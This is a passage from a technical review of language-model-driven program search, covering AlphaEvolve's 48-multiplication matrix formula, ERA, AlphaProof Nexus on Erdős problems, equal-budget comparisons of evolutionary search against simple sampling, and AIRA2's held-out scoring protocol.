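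The candidates were programs that search for suitable weights. AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical method and reached the final program after 15 changes to such things as the optimiser and the measure of error. A program scored well if it found a formula with few terms and did so from many random starting points. Numerical methods give weights that are only approximately right, so the evaluator rounded them to whole or half numbers to make sure the formula was exact. Anyone can check the formula by multiplying it out and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones.

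This check proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but not that 48 is the minimum. Epoch AI lists finding a shorter formula as an open problem.

Whether the result was new depends on what counts as the same problem. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that Waksman published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970. It works for any numbers that can be halved and for which a × b equals b × a, including complex numbers. Anyone who only wanted to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices has therefore been able to use fewer than 48 multiplications for over 50 years.

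However, Waksman's method fails when the entries are themselves matrices, because the order of multiplication then matters. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods still work, so they can be applied recursively, first to blocks of a large matrix and then to blocks within those blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed but could not be used recursively. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found a recursive method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, nobody had found a recursive method with fewer than 49 multiplications in the 56 years between Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's.

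The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels of 4×4 blocks, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90 per cent, of the multiplications that Strassen's needs. That does not make it faster in practice. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* counts 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's formula before any simplification, compared with 318 in Strassen's.

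A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) removed the need for complex numbers by using a change of coordinates to turn AlphaEvolve's formula into one with only rational weights (fractions and whole numbers). The new formula works in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave a version with smaller numerical errors.

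AlphaEvolve was the first to find a reusable 48-term formula for complex numbers, though earlier work had already gone below 49 terms. People derived the more widely usable version from AlphaEvolve's result. Finding the formula first doesn't show that evolutionary search was necessary, because another method with the same computing power might have found it too.

### ERA in biology, forecasting and neuroscience

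ERA, Google's tree search, scores its programs on data, and its publication in Nature means that the work has been through peer review. These are the main results that Aygün and colleagues report with figures or a leaderboard position:

| Task | Measure | Comparison | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining single-cell data from different laboratories | Average of 13 metrics; higher is better | Best published method on the OpenProblems leaderboard | Six datasets with 1.7 million cells, none used in the search | 14% higher |
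| Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States | Weighted interval score; lower is better | Combined forecast of the expert teams | The 2024–25 season, run afterwards | 26, against 29 for the experts |
| Forecasting many kinds of time series (GIFT-Eval) | Error relative to a simple seasonal forecast | Leaderboard of 18 May 2025 | 28 datasets from seven fields | Beat every entry, with a separate program for each dataset |

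The single-cell result is the best tested. ERA searched on a separate dataset, and the researchers chose each search's winner there before scoring it on the six others. Of 87 methods produced this way, 40 beat everything on the leaderboard. The 14 per cent figure is for the method that scored best on the test data, so it may be slightly inflated, but selection on the test data can't explain why nearly half of the methods beat the leaderboard.

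The top program combined two published methods, using ComBat to remove overall differences between laboratories and then BBKNN to match similar cells across them. Aygün and colleagues added and removed the ComBat step by hand, both in ERA's program and in the original BBKNN, and confirmed that it was critical to the improvement. This makes the result more useful than a better score alone, because other researchers can add the step to their own software.

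The COVID-19 comparison is less secure. The weighted interval score rewards accurate forecasts with realistic estimates of uncertainty. For each period, ERA chose a model using the preceding six weeks and then forecast the following weeks, so it did not use the outcomes it was predicting. But Aygün and colleagues ran the study with data as of 1 May 2025, while the expert teams had only the figures available each week. Later corrections to those figures may have helped ERA.

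Aygün and colleagues also say that 14 ERA models beat the experts' combined forecast, but in a much shorter test, with forecasts from only three dates. The forecasts from each date cover 52 states and territories over four weeks, but a few unusual weeks would affect most of the forecasts at once.

On GIFT-Eval, Aygün and colleagues also built a single program for all 28 datasets and describe it as "highly competitive" with the leaderboard. The search improved the program's average score across these same datasets, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do on data from other sources.

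On ZAPBench, a neuroscience benchmark, ERA predicted the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish brain. The main text leaves the scores to the supplement and claims "expert-level performance", a label that doesn't show which models ERA beat or by how much. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive model from scientific discovery, which they say requires reasoning about theories and causes.

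### AlphaEvolve in industry

In a May 2026 post, Novikov and colleagues list uses of AlphaEvolve at Google and among its customers. Google published all the figures. Novikov and colleagues cite no independent measurements and don't state which figures are based on simulation, so the last column gives only what their descriptions support.

| Use | Reported gain | Source and likely basis |
|---|---|---|
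| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | Google; a director at the sequencing company PacBio also reports higher accuracy |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | A neural network finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | Google; probably calculated on a model of a grid |
| Predicting the risk of natural disasters | 5% higher accuracy across 20 categories | Google; basis unclear |
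| Circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor | Ten times lower error | Google; may be measured on the processor or calculated |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less unnecessary writing to storage | Google; about its own system, basis unclear |
| Training a large model at Klarna | Twice the speed | Customer's system; a running time |
| Planning delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year | Customer's operations; may be driven or planned distances |
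| Predicting forces between atoms at Schrödinger | About four times the speed | Customer's software; a running time |

Running times are fairly easy to verify, but they measure only speed. Schrödinger's software simulates molecules, and running it four times as fast lets chemists screen more of them without making the simulations more accurate. The power-grid figure has a similar limitation, because a solution that works in a model of the grid may not work on the real one.

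Google has also built a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve into its next generation of AI chips. This is stronger evidence than most of the percentages, because mistakes in finished chips are expensive, so engineers have good reason to check a design first. But the post covers only what it calls AlphaEvolve's most significant impact, and doesn't count the projects where the system failed to help.

### Formal proofs of open conjectures

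*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) provides the missing count for one kind of problem. Its system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, searches over *proof sketches*, which are Lean files that may contain gaps marked "sorry". A language model edits a sketch, the Lean compiler reports any errors, and the model tries again. The model can also call AlphaProof to fill a gap. The search succeeds when a sketch has no gaps left and passes a final check that the statement to be proved has not changed.

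The most elaborate version of the system adds an evolving population of sketches. Evolutionary search requires a way to rank failed attempts by how promising they are, but Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. A cheaper language model therefore compares sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings influence which sketches the search develops further, but a proof still counts only if Lean accepts it.

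Tsoukalas and colleagues ran this version on 353 formal statements of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It proved nine of them (2.5 per cent), including two variants of the main problems. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9 per cent) from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

One of the nine, problem 125, concerns the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and those that do so in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The problem, open since 1996, asks whether the sums of a number from the first set and a number from the second always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to *N*, however large *N* gets. The system proved that they do not.

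The failed attempts show why an exact checker matters. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for some of the unsolved problems. Many left the whole difficulty in one unproved step that restated the problem. Others relied on results that the language model had made up and presented as well known. The rating model had scored these sketches above the alternatives, but Lean would not accept them as finished proofs.

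Lean can't check that a formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. The first formal version of problem 125 used a different technical definition of "density", the share of whole numbers that a set takes up, from the intended one. The system proved that version, then solved the problem again after the researchers corrected the statement. The system also settled a question from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real numbers, before Green explained that he had meant complex numbers. Numerical work then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it was one. For the integer sequences, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms, and people reviewed the successful cases.

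Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures. A basic version of the system, with no evolution and no AlphaProof, also solved all nine problems. It ran separate copies of the model that worked alone with feedback from Lean. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, including problem 125, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof's own tree search nor the basic version with smaller language models solved any of the nine.

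These results suggest that a strong language model and feedback from Lean mattered more than evolution. But the comparison covers only problems that the full version had already solved. The basic version might have solved some of the other 344, or failed on problems of a different kind. The Lean proof settles problem 125 whichever version found it, but a proof alone doesn't show how often the system succeeds or whether evolution was needed to find it.

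## Controlled comparisons: does the search procedure beat simple sampling?

To find out whether a result required a search procedure, researchers have to give a simpler method the same problem and resources. Several teams have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Independent sampling does nearly as well as evolutionary search on mathematical problems with quick, exact scores. On machine-learning tasks that take hours or days, showing the model its earlier attempts usually helps, but there is much less evidence that an elaborate rule for choosing among them does.

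### Mathematical problems on a $20 budget

Gideoni and colleagues compared evolutionary search with two simple methods on nine of the problems that Novikov and colleagues had given to AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system from Sakana AI. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The simple methods were independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The latter generated programs in batches of 20, included three earlier programs and their scores in each later prompt, and started over after ten batches.

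| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
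| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres around a central sphere, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both counts include two problems on which all three methods tied. On the other seven, independent sampling won two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. The evidence that simple methods are as good as evolution is stronger for sequential sampling. The wins on the sphere problem are weak evidence, because none of these methods got beyond 438 spheres and AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593.

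ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because testing all three methods cost over $70 each time. A second run could reverse several of the closer results. For independent sampling, the role of luck is easier to measure because the order of the samples doesn't matter. If *c* of *n* sampled programs match a rival's score, a smaller budget of *k* programs will include at least one of them with probability

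1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 10 out of 2,000 programs match the rival, for example, a budget of 500 programs has about a 94 per cent chance of including one. Gideoni and colleagues used this formula, and a similar calculation for sequential sampling, to estimate each method's chances at smaller budgets. They report that both simple methods compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20. But the calculation treats ShinkaEvolve's score as fixed, when it also depended on luck.

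The researchers tried to be fair to ShinkaEvolve by tuning its settings, because it was not competitive with the defaults, and by having one of its developers help with the runs. All three methods had the same budget in money, but the simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve divided its calls between that model and two cheaper ones. The simple methods were faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many of their programs could run at the same time.

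### Finding equations in data

*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) reports a similar tie, with more repetitions. The task was to find a formula that fits a set of measurements and makes accurate predictions outside their range. Li ran every method on 25 problems with three random seeds each, for 75 cases, and allowed 100 calls to a DeepSeek model per case. The error in the table is the average squared error divided by the variance of the data, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. A case counts as solved if the error outside the original range is below 0.000001.

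| Method | Median error | Cases solved, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.049 | 16 |
| Evolution from selected parents | 0.045 | 16 |
| Evolution with instructions to combine several parents | 0.200 | 11 |
| PTB-Search | 0.0000000047 | 50 |

Evolution therefore made almost no difference, and asking the model to combine good formulas made the results worse. Nearly 99 per cent of the combined formulas were valid, so invalid formulas can't explain the drop. Li also found that the quality of the first, independent proposals strongly predicted which runs would succeed. This is partly expected, because a run that starts with an excellent formula can succeed without improving it.

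PTB-Search is Li's alternative to evolution. It keeps the parts of the model's proposals and ignores how the model combined them. Suppose the true law for a weight on a spring is *a* = −2*x* − 0.3*v*³, where *a* is acceleration, *x* is position and *v* is velocity. One proposal might be −*x* − 0.5*v* and another *x*² − *v*³. Both are wrong, but between them they contain the two terms of the right answer. PTB-Search collects the terms from 100 independent proposals in a list, which Li calls a dictionary, and adds some generic mathematical terms. An ordinary program then looks for the set of at most six terms that best fits the data in

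ŷ = β₀ + β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₆φ₆

Here ŷ is the prediction and each φ is a term from the list. For any set of terms, the program can calculate the best weights β directly. It fits them on one part of the training data and checks them on another.

The program has to score whole sets, because a term that looks useful in one formula may be useless in another. In a larger test of 717 cases, methods that scored sets solved 165 to 169, while those that scored terms individually solved 74 to 78 from the same lists. Li also fed the results back to the model for four more generations. The best version stayed at about 50 of 75 cases solved, and the simplest fell to 38.

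Much of the improvement from 16 to 50 solved cases comes from conventional statistics, so it is not a fair measure of how much better PTB-Search uses the language model. The evolutionary loop had neither the generic terms nor the program that searches through sets. A list of generic terms alone solved 35 of the 75 cases. On 90 further cases that Li held out until the method was final, the generic terms solved 24 alone and 23 with the language model's terms added, although the combined list had about half the median error.

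PTB-Search also needs a problem whose answer is a sum of reusable terms. A program for packing items into bins can't be split up this way, so Li used bin packing only to test the evolutionary loop. On easy versions, independent sampling again tied with evolution. On harder ones, keeping earlier material and combining programs seemed to help, but adding generations did not. These tests cover a plain evolutionary loop with 100 calls, not a system like AlphaEvolve with thousands of calls and several islands.

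### Prompts and search spaces

The effect of a different prompt can easily be mistaken for the effect of a different search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and several hints, such as putting larger circles in the centre. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that contained almost no expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with the standard prompt, but in only one of the other three. Six runs are too few to be sure that the prompt mattered, since if it had no effect, four successes would still be split this way one time in five.

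Gideoni and colleagues then gave ShinkaEvolve's hints to the two simple methods, and both did worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. They suspect that the hints correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. If so, giving every method the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because one method's developers may have written the prompt to suit it.

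When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the uncertainty inequality problem, the search space had a larger effect than the search method. The problem concerns a function *f* and its Fourier transform, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Let *A*(*f*) be the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. For a certain class of functions, the product of this distance for *f* and for its transform can't fall below some constant, and each function that the search tries gives an upper bound on that constant. Novikov and colleagues built their functions from four polynomials multiplied by a bell curve, so the search had only three numbers to choose. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. Every method then lowered the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large as the one from searching the original space.

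Shrinking the search space had the opposite effect. When circles in the packing problem could have a radius of at most 0.1, all three methods reached the same, lower total of 2.514. If every method can reach the best answer a formulation allows, a tie on that problem can't be used to tell which method searches better.

### When earlier attempts help

Independent sampling did much worse than AIDE and sequential sampling on machine-learning competitions. Gideoni and colleagues tested all three methods on ten Kaggle competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU for each competition. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE in six competitions, while independent sampling did so in only two. AIDE and sequential sampling each beat the median human entrant in eight competitions, compared with four for independent sampling.

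Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so even with independent sampling, the researchers let the model read the error messages and repair each program until it worked. The advantage of sequential sampling must therefore come from something other than error messages, most likely from seeing other working programs. AIDE did no better than sequential sampling, even though only AIDE selects by score. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.9623 against 0.9620 in one competition, so six wins out of ten is good evidence only that the two are roughly equal.

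Showing the model earlier programs doesn't always help. On ten optimisation tasks from ALE-Bench, where each method wrote 50 programs per task, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight, and independent sampling had the best average. Gideoni and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a program instead of rewriting all of it, which may use up a small budget. It also works strictly in sequence, so it may commit too early to a poor approach.

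Results also depend on what the model sees of its earlier work. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict its score, write the code, test it and explain any difference between prediction and result. The agent wrote programs to find motifs, which are short DNA patterns where particular proteins attach, and one program outperformed STREME, a standard tool for the job. To test whether the procedure was responsible, Smith ran ten versions of the loop ten times each with the model GLM-4.7 and compared them with independent attempts by fresh agents. Each run of the loop produced 15 scored programs, so the fair comparison is with the best of 15 independent attempts, which scored about 0.846 on average.

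The full procedure scored 0.794 and used seven to eight times as many tokens. A simpler loop without the scientific steps scored 0.846, the same as independent attempts with an identical prompt. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat those attempts. But the simplest loop, which showed the model only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its last attempt, scored 0.890 and clearly beat the independent attempts.

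Smith made no independent attempts with this shortest prompt, so the prompt itself could explain part of the lead. However, runs with it started at about 0.775, close to the average independent attempt, which suggests that most of the improvement happened during the loop. They also used well under a million tokens per attempt, compared with about a million for a fresh agent. These results suggest that a loop can improve on sampling. A little feedback probably helped, while a long record of hypotheses and explanations hurt.

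The advantage disappeared on 53 sets of real DNA that the search had not used. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating real binding sites from other DNA. The best program from the simplest loop scored 0.874, the best independent attempt 0.876 and the best program from the full procedure 0.877. Smith identified these best programs by their scores on the real DNA, so they show what each method could produce, not what a user would have picked. The study also covers only one task and one model. Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what the model already knows, a much broader claim than these data can support.

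### Does it matter which attempt the model builds on?

Zou and colleagues compared six agents that differ mainly in how they choose what to try next, though each also kept its own prompts. Each agent ran three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, for a total of 324 runs. Every run used GPT-5.4 and had 100 experiments. The tasks included training a classifier with few labels and making a model forget selected data. The score for a task is

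max(0, (agent's test result − baseline's test result) / |best possible − worst possible|)

If accuracy can range from 0 to 1, an agent that raises it from 0.75 to 0.80 scores 0.05. The last column gives each agent's win rate against the others, including AdaptiveSearch, which the researchers added afterwards.

| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy at first, then several branches | 0.208 | 58.6% |
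| The AI Scientist-v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Greedy search of a tree | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution with islands | 0.151 | 52.8% |
| The AI Scientist (first version) | Separate ideas, planned in advance | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | Tree search with UCT | 0.132 | 28.4% |

The most complicated tree search and the simplest greedy search are practically tied. OpenEvolve's average is much lower, but it wins more comparisons than AIDE, because a few tasks with large improvements dominate the average. On one privacy task, greedy search scored 0.575 and OpenEvolve 0.032, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap between their averages.

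Greedy search is simple, but it uses both feedback and selection, so this tie is not between search and sampling. None of the six agents samples independently. The closest is the first AI Scientist, which lists its ideas in advance and doesn't let the results of one affect the others. It shares last place on mean improvement.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the best search method depends on how easy it is to find improvements. If many small changes help, greedy search improves at almost every step. If few do, it gets stuck, and a method with several branches is more likely to find an improvement. They divided the 18 tasks into nine with dense opportunities for improvement and nine with sparse ones. Averaging their results for each group gives greedy search 0.349 on the dense tasks and the AI Scientist-v2 0.318, but on the sparse tasks greedy search gets 0.035 and the AI Scientist-v2 0.067.

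The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The tasks were divided after the experiment, based on data from the same runs. In addition, about 60 per cent of the tree search's lead on the sparse tasks comes from a single task, on which its results varied greatly between runs.

AdaptiveSearch starts as a greedy search and, if it makes no progress for a set number of experiments, branches out from several of the best versions so far. It had the highest average, but Zou and colleagues tested it on the same 18 tasks that had given them the idea for it, so new tasks would be a better test.

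They also looked for signs during a run that predict its final result. Each correlation below can range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with final improvement |
|---|---|
| Average progress over the whole run | 0.784 |
| Number of experiments before the first improvement | −0.291 |
| Spread of the changes over many directions | −0.140 |
| Greatest distance of the code from the starting version | 0.115 |
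| Variety of solutions | 0.012 |
| Tokens used | −0.005 |

The first correlation is high partly because a run that ends well must have made progress at some point. The second may reflect differences between tasks more than differences between agents, because Zou and colleagues pooled all 18 tasks, and on an easy task every agent tends to improve both early and a lot. The third and fourth are statistically significant but too weak to help much in predicting how a single run will turn out. The lack of any relationship with variety suggests that trying many kinds of solution is not enough to get a good one.

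Operators may also limit what a better search policy can do. If an operator writes a program in one go and can't fix its own errors, a well-chosen parent is of little use when the new version crashes. As evidence, Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite a comparison by Toledo and colleagues, in which more advanced policies did not do significantly better than greedy search when the operators were fixed prompts, such as "draft" and "improve". Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that noisy scores may have hidden a real difference. A policy that chooses parents by score can't do much better than a greedy one if the scores are often wrong.

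### Evolution over three days

The strongest evidence for evolutionary search comes from AIRA2, a system built by Hambardzumyan and colleagues. They ran it three times on each of 30 Kaggle competitions, for 72 hours per run, and then removed one part at a time. Scores are percentile ranks, from 0 for last place to 100 for first, with standard errors between 3.4 and 3.9 points.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
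|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight processors | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Simpler operators that write a program in one go | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| No evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Full system, one processor | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Without evolution, eight agents kept writing solutions from scratch, and the system submitted the best one. This worked well for a few hours, but then scores almost stopped improving. The advantage of evolution grew from 5 points after 3 hours to 8 after 24 and 11 after 72. By then, evolution on one processor had nearly caught up with independent attempts on eight. The advantage at 24 hours is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the two results are treated as independent, so the steady growth is more convincing than the 24-hour result alone.

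The benefit of better operators shrank over the same period, from 5.5 points to 2.3. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the evolutionary loop eventually makes up for simple operators, because a later attempt can fix an earlier one's mistakes. After 72 hours, evolution with simple operators was 8.5 points ahead of better operators without evolution. Evolution can therefore be useful on long runs even with simple operators, though these may hide differences between policies on shorter runs.

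This experiment still doesn't show that the gain comes from choosing parents by score. In the version without evolution, each agent started over after submitting a solution, with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers therefore removed both feedback and selection, as Novikov and colleagues did in their tests of AlphaEvolve. A version that passed on randomly chosen earlier programs might have done as well as the full system.

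### Why the comparisons disagree

Differences in memory best explain the conflict. Gideoni and colleagues and Hambardzumyan and colleagues both found that independent attempts did poorly on Kaggle competitions. Only Gideoni and colleagues also tested feedback without selection, which did about as well as AIDE. Both studies could therefore be right if most of the benefit on these tasks comes from seeing earlier work. However, AIDE is a weaker system than AIRA2, and a 24-hour test on one processor may be too short for selection to have much effect.

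The size of the budget also matters. If quality follows a bell curve, going from 100 independent samples to 1,000 raises the expected best by only about 0.7 standard deviations. Feedback can improve the whole distribution of new candidates, so its advantage should grow with time, as it did for AIRA2. But a large budget doesn't guarantee that evolution will do better. In the comparison by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, independent sampling beat OpenEvolve on one mathematical problem after each had drawn 25,600 samples. A version of AlphaProof Nexus without evolution also solved the nine Erdős problems that the full system solved, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem.

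In the study by Gideoni and colleagues, a mathematical program runs for at most five minutes, so sampling can make up for many bad guesses. A system that trains neural networks for hours can't test as many candidates, so feedback might help it more. But independent sampling did best on ALE-Bench with only 50 programs per task, so evaluation time at most partly explains when feedback helps.

Noise can make a good search policy look useless because the search builds on candidates that scored well by chance. In AIRA2, removing the measures that kept scores consistent lowered the 24-hour result to 56.8, below the 64.0 it reached without evolution. But noise can't explain the ties on mathematical problems, where the scores are exact. The search space is a better explanation there, at least where every method reached the same value. Kaggle competitions leave more room for improvement, because no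 method in these studies came close to winning all of them.

The word "simple" also covers very different methods. Gideoni and colleagues use it for sampling with no selection. The simplest agent in Zou and colleagues' study is a greedy search, which selects more strictly than any other method they tested. Its success is evidence against complicated policies, but it doesn't show that selection is unnecessary. The search method used for comparison matters just as much, since ShinkaEvolve needed tuning before it was competitive and Li tested only a basic evolutionary loop.

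### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

An equal-budget comparison should use the same model, search space, starting program and evaluator for every method. If one method divides its calls between a strong model and a cheap one, the others should use the same mixture or be tested with it separately. Hints in the prompt that help one method can harm another, so a good solution is to run every method twice, once with a short common prompt and once with a prompt tuned for that method, with the same amount of tuning for each.

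A comparison should set the budget in whichever unit is scarcest in practice and report the other units too. Smith allowed 15 scored programs per run, which would suit a task with expensive experiments. But each run of the full procedure used 111 million tokens, enough for about 110 independent attempts. If tokens were the limit, the procedure should be compared with the best of 110 attempts, and it would look even worse.

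The comparison should also include enough methods to measure the effect of each part of the search separately. For the tomato classifier, the team could test independent sampling, prompts with random earlier versions, greedy search and the full system. The difference between the first two measures the effect of feedback. The difference between random and greedy choice of earlier versions measures the effect of simple selection, and the difference between greedy search and the full system shows whether a more elaborate policy improves results enough to justify its complexity.

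Every method needs the same number of repeated runs, and confirming small differences takes many runs. In Smith's study, the simplest loop beat the plain loop without scientific steps by 0.029, and confirming a gap of that size would take about 45 runs of each. Averages can also mislead. Gideoni and colleagues imagine one method that always scores 20 per cent and another that scores 12 per cent nine times out of ten and 100 per cent otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8 per cent, but usually loses. They recommend reporting how often a run of one method beats a run of the other. But the second method may be better for a team that wants a record and can check the answer exactly, because the team can run it ten times and keep the best result.

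Researchers should decide before the runs how small a difference counts as a tie, and tune their methods on other tasks. They should compare each method's final winner on a test set, because a method can win on the search score while its programs get worse. In one of Smith's runs, the search score kept rising while the score on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

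## Held-out tests and audits: gains that belong only to the benchmark

A search can find an excellent program and then submit a worse one. Toledo and colleagues measured how often this happened in AIRA-dojo, their search system for Kaggle competitions, which award medals to entries near the top of the leaderboard. AIRA-dojo normally submits the candidate with the best validation score. If it had submitted the one with the best test score instead, the share of runs that earned a medal would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues' summary of the experiment.

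Medals depend on the test score, so if any candidate earns one, the candidate with the best test score does. So in 9 to 13 per cent of runs, AIRA-dojo had already written a medal-winning program but did not select it. No real team could recover all of these medals, because choosing by test score also picks programs that were lucky on the test set. But part of the loss comes from unreliable validation scores, and a better evaluator can reduce that part.

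### How AIRA2 scores its candidates

AIDE and AIRA-dojo let each candidate program split the data and report its own validation score. In AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues took both jobs away from the agents that write the programs:

1. Before the search, AIRA2 randomly splits the labelled data into a training set (80 per cent), a search set (10 per cent) and a selection set (10 per cent). Every candidate and every repeated run uses the same split.
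2. The agents train on the training set. They can't see the correct answers for the other two sets.
3. When an agent submits a program, AIRA2 runs it in a separate copy of the computing environment and scores it on the search set. The agent sees only the score.
4. The evolutionary search uses these scores to choose parents.
5. When time runs out, AIRA2 picks the candidate with the best score on the selection set, which the search has not used.
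6. The competition's own test set then measures the result.

The search set and the selection set are both validation data. Holding them out leaves AIRA2 with a fifth less training data, and it does not retrain the winner on the full data at the end.

The researchers also ran a version in which the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores.

| Measure | Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
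|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile rank | AIRA2's protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Mean percentile rank | Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Runs that earned a medal | AIRA2's protocol | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Runs that earned a medal | Agents score themselves | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the protocol's benefit was 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The averages in their results table differ by slightly more, 15.0 and 19.7 points. With either set of figures, the benefit is more than twice its standard error. The 72-hour benefit also exceeds the 11 points that AIRA2 lost when it ran without evolution, so on these tasks reliable scoring mattered at least as much as the search method.

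### Noise or memorisation?

Toledo and colleagues found that long searches eventually did worse on the test set and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noise and inconsistent scoring instead. If each program makes its own validation split, some programs score well because their validation examples happen to be easy, and the search then builds on those programs.

The main evidence is a comparison within AIRA2. Test results kept improving during the run whether programs were chosen by their scores on the search set or on the selection set, which the search never used, and the difference between the two was marginal. If the search had gradually adapted to the search set, the programs with the best search-set scores should have started to do worse on the test set, and choosing by selection-set score should have found better ones. Choosing by test score would have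 added only about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72.

This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit its search set much in three days. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in the older systems, because the protocol fixed the split, hid the answers, moved the scoring outside the agents' control and added a separate selection set all at once. The selection set made little difference, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the other three changes. The decline is also hard to see in the averages above, where the self-scoring version stops improving after 24 hours but barely gets worse.

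One failure that the researchers describe was systematic. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, an agent's program stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the program had predicted. A search that ranks programs by this score will keep this one as its best candidate for the rest of the run. Repeating the run would give 0.0 again, so averaging over seeds doesn't protect against this kind of bug, but scoring the predictions outside the agent's program does.

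"Memorisation" here means memorising the search set only. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and the language model may have seen them during training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search could give the model more chances to recall one. A recalled solution would also do well on the test set, so testing on that set can't detect the problem. They also warn that true overfitting may appear as agents get larger budgets.

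### Evolved agents against a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues found a clearer case of selection by luck. They searched for good scaffolds, which are small programs that organise a language model's work on a mathematics question, for instance by having it write several solutions and then check them. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, up to 10 times per question. The three search methods were independent sampling, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, an earlier system that designs agents automatically.

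Each candidate scaffold answered the 30 AIME 2024 questions three times. The researchers then tested the best scaffold from each search on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's training data ended. They compared these with two scaffolds that need no search. One asks the model each question five times and gives the most common answer, and the other asks ten times.

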